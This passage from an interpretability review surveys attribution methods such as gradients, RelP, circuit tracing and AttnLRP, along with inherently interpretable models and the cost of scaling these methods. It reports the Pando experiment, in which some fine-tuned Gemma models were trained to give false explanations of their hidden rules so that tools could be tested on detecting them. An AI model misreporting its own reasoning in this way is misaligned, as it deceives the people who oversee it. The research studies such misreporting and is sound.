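An inaccurate method can still be useful. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested usefulness by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden rules. Each model saw ten pieces of information, such as a car's brand and year, and answered yes or no according to a random decision tree that used one to four of them. Some models also learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

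Another language model, GPT-5.1, then tried to work out each rule from ten examples of the model's answers, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows how often the resulting rule predicted the model's other answers. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 percentage points.

| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
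|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradients and RelP, which modifies the backward pass, were the only sources of internal information that consistently helped. They were much better at showing which fields mattered than at revealing the exact rule. In one of the three scenarios, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variance in RelP's scores, compared with 19% for plain gradients and at most about 2% for the other tools tested. This fits the evidence that modified gradients rank words better than plain gradients do.

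But the practical gain was small. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree and never looked inside the model scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings, about as well as gradients. Circuit tracing may also have been at a disadvantage, because its transcoders came from a public collection and weren't trained on the fine-tuned models. Since every model had 2 billion parameters, the experiment can't show whether gradients become more or less useful with size.

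### Real failures and models built for interpretation

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to investigate why models fail on standard benchmarks. They attributed the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a better alternative:

M = logit(wrong token) − logit(alternative)

One study compared attribution patterns in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training. The attributions were informative for some failures but not for others. A difference in patterns between two sizes wouldn't show which attributions were more accurate, because the models may also compute their answers differently.

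Many failures didn't suit the method. The researchers kept a case only if replacing one wrong token corrected the model's behavior and the difference in logits was greater than 1. On GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, this left 17% of 300 failures. Their results therefore cover failures that start with one identifiable token, and a long chain of poor decisions may have no such token.

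Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, changed the model instead of the attribution method. Their company, Guide Labs, trained models with an extra module, just before the output, that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts plus a remainder. The largest, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Its training included masked tokens, so a researcher can use a mask as the "no information" baseline without giving the model an unfamiliar input.

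The module reduced performance by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of training compute, while all of Guide Labs' interpretability measures improved with scale. For example, larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

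This is the clearest case of interpretability improving with scale, but it involves attributing the output to concepts rather than to input words. Each concept's contribution to the output is exact because the last step is a sum. The concepts themselves come from an ordinary transformer with softmax attention, so saturation could still interfere with tracing a concept back to the words that triggered it.

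### Obstacles at large scale

Memory is the most immediate problem. In a forward pass, a model can discard most of a layer's activations once it has computed the next layer, but a backward pass needs them again. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which outputs a vector of 16,384 components for every token. Storing these vectors at two bytes per component takes about 4 gigabytes for a text of 1,024 tokens and 541 gigabytes for a text of 131,072 tokens. The model's weights take another 810 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers can store only some of the activations and recompute the rest, which takes roughly one more forward pass.

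Attention weights take far more space because their number grows with the square of the text length. The weights for all 16,128 heads of the same model would occupy about 17 gigabytes at 1,024 tokens and 277 terabytes at 131,072. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention therefore compute the weights in small blocks, discard them, and compute them again during the backward pass. Ordinary gradients still work with these programs, but GIM changes how the gradient passes through the softmax, and measuring attention entropy requires the weights themselves. To use GIM or measure entropy, researchers have to modify the programs or use slower ones.

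Attribution graphs scale worse than single attributions. The GAIA2 failures that Tan and colleagues studied averaged 12,374 input tokens. At that length, tracing each token's vector separately in all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B would take about 445,000 backward passes. Tan and colleagues made the task manageable by combining many targets in one pass, dropping weak connections and treating each vector as a single unit. Even so, limited computing resources kept them to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

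Cross-layer transcoders also grow quickly with depth. A feature can write to its own layer and every later one, so a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 output matrices, compared with L if each feature writes to only one layer. With the same number of features per layer, that is 9 times as many for 17 layers and 63.5 times as many for the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B.

Many of the largest models add another nonlinearity. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Suppose the router picks only the highest-scoring expert, and expert A scores 2.0 while expert B scores 1.9. A patch that raises B's score by 0.2 sends the token to B, and the output can change abruptly. The gradient doesn't reflect B's output, because B never ran on the original prompt. Holding the routing fixed would make the gradient accurate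 for the chosen expert but, as with frozen attention, would leave out why the router selected it. Zhang and Wang, and separately Kramár and colleagues, measured attribution error in models without such routing, so their results don't cover this problem.

Closed weights limit who can check the results. Outside researchers can't compute gradients or patch activations in Claude, so they depend on Anthropic's own interventions. They can do both in open models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3. Running gradient attribution on such a model takes one backward pass, but validating its estimates requires patching parts of the model directly, including a random sample of those with low estimates.
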